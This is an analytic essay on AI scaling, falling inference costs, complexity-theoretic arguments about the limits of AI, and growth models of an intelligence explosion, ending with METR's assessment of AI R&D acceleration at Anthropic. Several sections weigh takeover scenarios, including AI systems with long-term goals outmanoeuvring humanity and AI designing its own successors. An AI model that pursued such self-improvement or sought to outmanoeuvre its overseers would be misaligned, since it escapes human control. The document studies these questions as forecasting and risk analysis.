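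With β = 0.28, a company that has trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 120 trillion to halve the data term. Synthetic data could help when human text runs short. For mathematics and programming, a model can write solutions and a checker can discard the wrong ones, which yields as much correct material as the company can afford to generate. AI companies use synthetic data widely, but Patel and Han did not test how well it can replace new text. If it can't, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

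Finally, a model can do more computation when it answers, by reasoning at length or trying several solutions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on three of four measures of ability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. These models combined longer answers with more reinforcement learning, so the study can't separate the two effects. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allowed only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools. Unlike training, the extra computation at answer time must also be repeated for every question.

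### How fast the price is falling

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that this cost has fallen four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the cost of computing.

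One example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached that score at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it at about 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates this as a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold per year, which is far from typical. Earlier estimates also varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a source that put the yearly fall at 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

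A steady percentage fall in price is exponential, so it can offset exponential costs. If each step of improvement takes ten times the resources and prices fall 13-fold per year, a constant budget pays for slightly more than one step a year. But Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is for the cost of running models that match an existing score. The cost of training a model to reach a new score may fall much more slowly.

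### The break in pretraining loss in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the published losses of OpenAI's base models, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

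If compute grew by the same factor every year and nothing else changed, a power law would make the loss fall by a little less each year. An acceleration therefore means that something else changed. A scaling law relates loss to resources, so an acceleration in OpenAI's chart, which plots loss by date, doesn't mean that the law failed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, a version OpenAI has not published.

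The break could have occurred without any change in the scaling law. Suppose Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's code. A fall from 0.93 to 0.908, one year at the old rate, would then take 1.6 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by any gains in efficiency). A fall from 0.80 to 0.722, half a year at the new rate, would take about eight times as much. A company could achieve the eightfold increase with a much larger training run, better data and methods, or both. The true exponent for this code is unknown, so these figures are only illustrative.

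One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, in which GPT-4.5, an earlier and larger model, had already reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5. It also fits Techkoll's report that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and that its decline has sped up less clearly since. If OpenAI was catching up, part of the new rate is temporary. Another possible cause is AI's growing help with research, which METR believes has sped up progress at Anthropic and which could last.

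The measurement may partly explain the curve's shape. Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the test set is small. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the first line too flat, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later.

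According to Techkoll, two broader measures of ability, ECI and METR's own index, show no matching change in trend in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that some models gain more than others from writing longer answers, so benchmark scores can rise while the loss stays flat, as happened before 2026.

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The new rate is based on a few models from a period of less than a year, too few to tell which rate better predicts future progress.

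## The argument that computational hardness limits advanced AI

Some writers conclude from barriers like these that advanced AI will change the world much less than people expect. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in two guest blog posts that an AI could not make itself superintelligent in an instant. His reason, given in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, is that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly", and his main example is simulating molecules. Hertling (2014) replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* that the question depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a related argument about jobs. He wrote that people who can make progress on mathematical problems that are hard for computers will never run out of work, because some such problems will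 always exist.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the missing steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
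6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If this is true of each AI, it is true of all AIs together.
8. So advanced AI will have only small long-term consequences.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but Branwen considers each of the first five questionable or false. The conclusion also goes further than Naam, who thinks digital minds are possible and would be "a big deal", and denies only that they would lead to a sudden takeoff. Naam's calculation of how fast an AI could improve itself is a separate argument about the difficulty of AI research.

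### Are the important tasks hard?

Planning, theorem proving, training neural networks and playing Go are all hard in the formal sense. But the proofs concern methods that give exact answers on every input, which people rarely need. Codebreaking is an extreme example. Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency bugged computers in the post, tapped cables between data centres and obtained secret keys, which spare an attacker from having to factor anything. Branwen concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

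A complexity theorist who replied to Branwen accepted the general point but argued that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Airlines work hard to schedule flights and still probably miss the best schedule. No program can reliably find every bug in other programs. The theorist also thought everyday problems are often harder than breaking codes, because a code has to be easy to decode for anyone who has the key. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* points out that easily folded proteins are poor evidence against this view, because evolution selected for them.

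This is a good argument that exact answers are out of reach, but an airline only needs a better schedule than its rivals have. The theorist agreed that hardness would not stop an AI from outperforming people. Working out the exact result of a randomly chosen Go position might be impossible even for a computer the size of the galaxy, but to win, a program only has to play better than its opponent.

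The claim that hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes holds for some inputs but is badly wrong for others. No SAT solver can handle certain formulas with a few hundred variables. But *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a 2012 paper in which a planning program translated a satellite-scheduling task into a formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, excluding the translation, and never had to undo a guess.

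### How far ahead the best agent can get

If two agents use the same exponential method, speed alone gives the faster one little advantage. A person checking one combination of yes/no values per second for 80 years could exhaust the combinations for about 31 variables, while a machine checking 10¹⁸ per second could do so for about 76 variables in a day.

Differences in method matter much more. If a second machine of the same speed had a method that took 1.1ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, it could handle 554 variables in a day. Both methods take exponential time, so we can infer little about how far apart two agents can be from the fact that a problem takes exponential time. Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, makes a similar point about P and NP. He argues that robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones evolution gave us to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

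Extra hardware helps more when a task has a useful approximation that takes n² or n³ steps. A millionfold increase in computing power then allows problems 1,000 times as large for n² steps, or 100 times as large for n³.

### What a small advantage is worth

When agents compete, even a small lead can bring large rewards, though mainly to those who can keep it. Suppose a delivery company's profit is 3% of its revenue. If better route-planning software cuts its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by nearly half. Once its rivals buy the same software, competition forces them all to pass most of the savings on to customers.

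Branwen also compares neuron counts across animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet humans control the planet. The comparison is suggestive, but neurons only partly explain human power. People have had much the same brains since they were hunter-gatherers, and most of their power came later, from knowledge they shared and accumulated.

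Small advantages can also add up over time. In 2016 the best chess program was rated about 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it wins a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time.

Naam cites the chipmaker Intel as evidence against runaway growth. Intel used its chips to design better ones, and the result was a steady doubling of performance every couple of years, not a sudden takeoff. This is fair evidence against a takeoff within days, but it contradicts the premise that slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences, because ten doublings multiply performance by about a thousand.

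### Planning under uncertainty

A better reason to expect small rewards is that some decisions depend on unpredictable events. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future. They accept that AI may far surpass people in engineering and science, but dispute the scenario in which AI systems with long-term goals outmanoeuvre humanity.

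They ask readers to imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate strategies that depend on many moves and countermoves. In a chaotic system such as the weather, starting with smaller errors lets a forecaster predict only a little further ahead. That may help a lot in planning for next week, but not for next year, when nobody can do better than long-run averages.

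Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data on men's scores in army entrance tests as evidence that leadership rewards this kind of skill less than other work does. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament scored 0.7 above. Doctors scored 1.2 above but earned a third as much as the chief executives. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

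The data only weakly support a claim about AI. The chief executives' scores rose with company size, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, so the skill may matter more in bigger jobs. Companies also choose leaders for other qualities, such as experience and connections. And differences among people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

Acting well over a long period also doesn't always require long-range forecasts. A firm that measures results every day and corrects mistakes quickly can outperform a slower rival for ten years without a ten-year plan. An AI chief executive might have this advantage even if its forecasts were no better than a person's. Barak and Edelman could reply that human leaders with AI assistants would react almost as quickly, which is plausible if people don't slow the process down.

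Their distinction between short-term and long-term work is also less clear than it looks. They class science as short-term because a paper can be judged on its own merits. One reader objected that Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was a long-term plan, and that nobody could be sure of its value until Grigori Perelman completed it. In any case, improving AI systems falls on the technical side of their distinction, so their argument gives little reason to expect slow progress in AI research.

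### Many copies and slow experiments

Even if each AI had only a small effect, there could be a great many of them. Producing a human Go champion takes more than 15 years of training and selection from millions of children, while a company can copy a champion program onto another computer. The premise that small individual effects add up to a small total effect is therefore hard to defend on computational grounds, though it is more plausible if something other than thinking limits progress.

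In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, Christoph Hartmann, who has a PhD in computational neuroscience, argues that computing power, algorithms and training data will all approach limits. Once AI has absorbed what people have written, it will have to discover new things, and that requires experiments. A million copies of an AI could run a million experiments at once, but they couldn't make a two-year drug trial finish sooner. He thinks simulations can't replace these experiments because they contain only what their designers already know. He also thinks the world is too unpredictable for much greater intelligence to bring much greater power.

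Hartmann is right that a single limit is enough to end exponential growth, but this doesn't determine where growth will end. He suggests a ceiling at about the level of a very intelligent person who knows everything humans know. Commenters replied that growth could level off far above that. They argued that better learning algorithms must be possible, since people learn from much less text than language models do. They also pointed out that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, far more slowly than computer chips operate. Hartmann answered that much of the brain's training may have happened in advance, through evolution, which would make the brain a less encouraging example of learning from little data.

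The need for experiments is the most persuasive limit he describes, because no amount of computation removes it. It matters most in medicine and robotics and least in mathematics, where a program can check a new result without waiting for a physical experiment.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) have tried to replace this kind of argument with a theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they prove that creating AI with human-like thinking is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She also has perfect data, in which each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it.

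Dr. Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, sounds very easy. She has to find a program, no larger than some limit K, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If situations are strings of 100 bits and half of the possible behaviours are appropriate in each, a program that is right 50.01% of the time might be good enough. Her method doesn't have to succeed on every run.

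The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of random examples, each a string x with a label y that is 0 or 1. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. The only obvious way to recognise the first case is to find the program, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size allowed. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved a hardness result which implies that the problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

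The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give her method the examples, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect small program exists, the method should find one that beats chance. If no small program beats chance, the method can't find one either. The test therefore shows which case is true.
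5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. So Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that cannot approximate human behaviour, however impressive it looks. They extend the claim to single abilities such as language and perception. They also argue that engineers could not build human-like AI one ability at a time, because if the parts were easy to learn and easy to combine, the whole would be easy too, which the theorem rules out.

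### Where the proof fails

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from a source that may have nothing to do with humans. The method might work well on human data and fail on these examples. To reach a contradiction, the proof has to assume that the method can learn from examples generated by any fast program. Theorists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this, and AI companies are not trying to build such a method.

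Guerzhoy observes that the same reasoning would "prove" image classification intractable, because replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" leaves the mathematics unchanged. Yet neural networks have classified these photographs well since 2012. The proof would even apply to sorting images by whether they are darker or brighter than average, which takes a few lines of code. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether it has only two variables per clause, which would make it easy.

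Could someone repair the proof? Guerzhoy describes several obstacles:

- Someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically. It has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and most sentences are grammatical. Requiring only that a fast program can generate the data leaves out almost all of this.
- A proof would have to deal with inductive bias, because a particular learner may suit human behaviour well, just as convolutional networks suit photographs.
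- Some human behaviour really is unlearnable, such as the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret key. But nobody needs an AI to predict that, and other people can't predict it either.

One might still argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes every hard function. Guerzhoy replies that this would matter only if the data left out what people write down along the way. Including these intermediate steps may make learning much easier, as it does for parities.

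The claim that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations" is also less damaging than it sounds, because the same is true of every person and of any system that fails in even one situation in a million. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations that can be described with 1,000 bits, and a millionth of them is still about 2⁹⁸⁰.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They say that supporting such a claim would require a fast procedure that provably succeeds. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no such proof and does not claim that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. But engineers often have good reason to expect a method to work even without a guarantee, as users of SAT solvers do every day.

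Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, still defend impossibility, but on different grounds. They argue that human intelligence arises from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. Even if that is true, machines might still do what intelligent people do, just as a chess program beats grandmasters without modelling their brains. Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data. Leakage is a serious problem with many benchmarks, but it can't explain a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

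### Open mathematical problems as a test case

Theorem proving is a good test of the argument because it is hard in the sense the argument requires. A program can check a formal proof quickly, but deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete in standard formal systems. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 symbols. The complexity theorist who replied to Branwen listed theorem proving among the problems that AI would never solve in general, but also predicted that computers would prove more theorems than people.

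AI began to solve well-known open problems in 2026. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. The model supplied the main idea, and professional mathematicians checked the result.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved or advanced 372 open problems. Besides the Unique Games Conjecture, they included a proof that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9% of them.

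These successes don't contradict the NP-completeness of finding proofs, which concerns arbitrary statements. Mathematicians choose problems that connect to existing theory, and a model can use that theory to guide its search instead of trying strings at random. But the successes count against several of the premises. A model found proofs that specialists had missed for decades, so it was more than slightly ahead of them on those problems. And even if the new proofs are only a little harder to find than the ones humans had already found, they are far more valuable than a repetition of known results. Myhrvold was right that some mathematical problems will always be hard, but that doesn't mean only people can solve the others.

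The failures are harder to interpret. A problem may have resisted the model because its shortest proof is enormous, because it needs an idea the model was unlikely to find, or because one attempt wasn't enough. How much further attempts would help depends on the explanation. If every problem had an independent 9.3% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would solve about 62% of them. If the model could solve 9.3% of the problems every time and the rest never, nine more attempts would solve no more. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but a success rate based mostly on single attempts isn't enough to tell where.

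The list of problems also makes the failure rate look worse than it would on ordinary mathematics. No one had solved any of them before, and almost all were on the list because people had tried and failed. The failures do show that the model is far from being able to prove whatever it is asked to, and Fortnow notes that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about how AI will perform in fields where checking is slow or unreliable. A model that can solve a famous mathematical problem may still be unable to speed up a clinical trial. Proofs don't require experiments or forecasts, so Hartmann's limits on experiments and Barak and Edelman's limits on planning don't apply to them.

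### Optiland

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems. Computer scientists joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven prizes, because a practical version of P = NP would make it easy to find any proof of reasonable length, including the proofs for the other six. Fortnow recalls this joke in *Another Step Towards Optiland* and notes that a computer has since, without P = NP, produced a formal proof for one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

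"Optiland" is his name for a world that gets the benefits of P = NP while keeping its cryptography. In 2022 he thought the world was heading there but still had far to go. Machine learning was bad at arithmetic, and he dreamed of an AI that could fill in the details of his own informal proofs. He admits he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He now says people are running out of real-world problems that still require P = NP, and asks what it would offer, apart from breaking codes, that other methods don't.

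An efficient algorithm for NP problems could find an airline's best possible schedule and prove that no better one exists. It could solve random 3-SAT formulas of any practical size at the hardest ratio of clauses to variables. It could also carry out the search Aaronson describes for a short program that reproduces most of Wikipedia. No current method can do these things reliably, so Fortnow's view is not reasonable as a claim about what is possible. It is reasonable as a judgment about what people need, because businesses seldom need a provably perfect answer.

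The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced a month after Fortnow wrote in November make the cryptographic half of Optiland look less secure. The world may be able to keep strong encryption, but only by replacing some existing systems.

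## Models of AI research when progress gets harder

AI research may become harder as AI improves. If the difficulty rises faster than the research output of the improving AI systems, it could prevent an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating.

### Naam's calculation

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a calculation from Naam's first post. If the work needed to design a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

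The 70% figure assumes that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If a team of intelligence 1 can design a mind of intelligence 1 in a year, an AI of intelligence 2 does twice as much work in that time. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2.

On these numbers, though, the team must have spent four years building the AI, while the AI gets only one year to build its successor. With four years, it would reach 2.83, a 41% improvement on itself. Naam's second post makes the more generous assumption that an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. If every generation gets the same amount of time and difficulty still grows as the square of intelligence, the sequence is 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, and never passes 4. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

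Both versions assume that every AI designs its successor from nothing. Branwen objects that an AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no work. Further work would then add to what earlier designers had done. Suppose it takes I² units of work in total to reach intelligence I, and an AI of intelligence I does I units a year. The next point of intelligence requires about 2I units, so it takes about two years at any level. The total work still grows as the square of intelligence, but intelligence now rises steadily and has no ceiling.

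Naam says his curves also leave out any new hardware the AI gets over time. Branwen replies that a capable AI would acquire more computing power, as people and companies do.

### When progress explodes

A simple model separates the possible outcomes. Let I be capability, measured on a scale like a chess rating. Each additional point multiplies the difficulty of further progress by eᵏ and the research output of the AI systems by eᵐ. The rate of progress is output divided by difficulty:

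dI/dt = c·e^((m−k)I)

Here t is time and c is the rate of progress at I = 0. Starting from there, the solution depends on which of m and k is larger:

- If m is larger than k, each point takes less time than the one before, and capability becomes infinite at time 1/(c(m − k)).
- If m equals k, capability rises in a straight line, I = ct.
- If m is smaller than k, capability rises only logarithmically, as I = ln(1 + c(k − m)t)/(k − m).

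Difficulty grows exponentially in all three cases, so exponential difficulty alone doesn't determine whether progress accelerates. The infinity in the first case is unrealistic because m and k can't stay constant forever, but progress could accelerate for a long time before they change.

### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an equivalent model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all AI research and that the amount of hardware is fixed, so only software can improve. Their parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles. In the model above, r is m/k, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

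In their example, a single AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling grows.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
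| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.71 |

In the last row, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only eight months in total.

An r below 1 still allows a burst of fast progress. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

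Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with past growth in efficiency. Forethought's report collects estimates for several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

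The figure for SAT solvers is high even though SAT is NP-hard. So research can make rapid progress on a problem that is exponentially hard in the worst case.

None of these estimates is for language models, although Forethought mentions preliminary work by Epoch AI that puts r at least as high for them as for image recognition. The estimates also measure research effort crudely, often by counting researchers. They leave out two factors that Eth and Davidson allow for: gains from fine-tuning and faster operation, which multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities, which can matter more than efficiency. Each might double r, which brings their best guess for r to between 1 and 4.

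They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because growing computing power may explain much of past software progress. This range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't determine whether progress would explode. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene. Other experts disagree about the odds, according to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

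### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This is strong evidence that research gets harder, but it doesn't imply an r below 1. Chip density doubled about 20 times over that period, or roughly every two years, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Davidson's estimates for the price of computing are similar, at about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

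In the economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has grown faster than output per person, which corresponds to an r below 1. So whether AI can keep accelerating its own development depends partly on whether AI software is more like chips or the wider economy.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad draws on this kind of evidence to argue that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. His reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up the whole process, and physical resources are limited. He also points out that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only linear gains in performance.

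Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion, since nobody has measured m and k for AI systems that run their own research. But linear gains from exponential inputs aren't evidence against an explosion. Suppose people do all the research, so m is 0, and their total effort grows as e^(gt). Capability in the model then rises linearly, at g/k points a year. This linear trend is evidence about k, but not about what happens when AI starts doing the research.

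### Whether experiments limit progress

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a shortage of computing power could hold up research however many AI systems are working on it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple rule in which research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments. With a fixed amount of computing power, a hundred times as much labour makes research only ten times as fast. This rule halves m in the growth model, so an explosion requires research labour to grow more than twice as fast with capability as difficulty does.

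However, better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a doubling in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, research output doubles and m returns to its full value. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, which would let every researcher with a laptop run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and spend more time on methods that need little computing power, such as prompting.

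This may not work if the experiments that matter are always about as large as the hardware allows. Eth and Davidson concede that researchers may have made many past discoveries by being the first to try methods at a new scale, which they couldn't do with fixed hardware. The square-root rule may also overstate how much extra researchers help. If every idea needs one test of a fixed size, adding researchers stops helping once all the chips are busy. It is hard to settle this with past data because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together.

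Training time is another possible limit. If each generation of AI took two months to train and could be at most ten times as good as the last, progress could be exponential but no faster. But developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a system with ten times the effective compute and still cut the two months to about 20 days. Eth and Davidson therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* likewise concludes that none of diminishing returns, retraining or costly experiments is decisive.

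### How far progress could run

Physical limits would eventually stop any feedback loop. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how far effective compute could still grow.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ times | Learning as efficiently as the brain, then improving on it |
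| Chip technology | 10⁶ times | Landauer's limit, the least energy it can take to erase a bit |
| Chip production on Earth | 10⁵ times | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| Chip production in space | a further 10⁹ times | Capturing all the Sun's energy |

Software alone could therefore raise effective compute 10¹³-fold. Adding better chips would raise this to 10¹⁹-fold, and adding more chips would raise it to 10²⁴-fold with the energy available on Earth, or 10³³-fold with all the Sun's energy.

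The figure for software is the least certain, because most of it comes from a guess about how far the brain is from the best possible learner. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that OpenAI would use 10²⁹ operations to train GPT-6, which had not yet appeared, so matching the brain would cut the operations needed by a factor of 10⁵. They then multiply this by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹² for better data and algorithms than the brain's, and take the middle of the resulting range.

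Progress could also take a long time to reach a high limit. A 10¹³-fold increase is about 43 doublings. If r stayed constant, these would take less than eight months in the last row of Forethought's example, about seven years in the middle row, and more than 12 million years in the first. In practice r would fall towards zero near the limit, so even an explosion would slow down before reaching it.

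### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside research group, has examined an early form of this feedback loop. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is quite unsure of this figure and would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

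According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks on METR's assessment. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The published estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating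 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. An acceleration can have other causes, such as the earlier arrival of reasoning models. METR also found that AI working without human help was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that AI that designs its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

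Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions matter most for METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, since that finding bears most directly on an explosion. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026) broadly agrees with METR on Anthropic's behalf. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but declines to give the committee the full report.

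Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, infers that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Growth in training compute also contributes to progress and has not sped up, so software research has to advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. By the square-root rule, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current multiple of labour at about ten.

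Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. This agreement is weak support, because people judge their own productivity poorly. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and question framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much AI helps with research. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If progress comes to depend on such choices, m will be lower than one would expect from gains on well-specified tasks.

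AI could double the pace of progress without causing an explosion. Suppose that hiring and new chips still make research effort grow as e^(gt), and that AI multiplies this effort by e^(mI). If m is smaller than k, the pace settles at g/(k − m) points a year, compared with g/k without AI. When m is half of k, so that r is 0.5, this is twice the pace without AI. If r is above 1, the pace keeps rising. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

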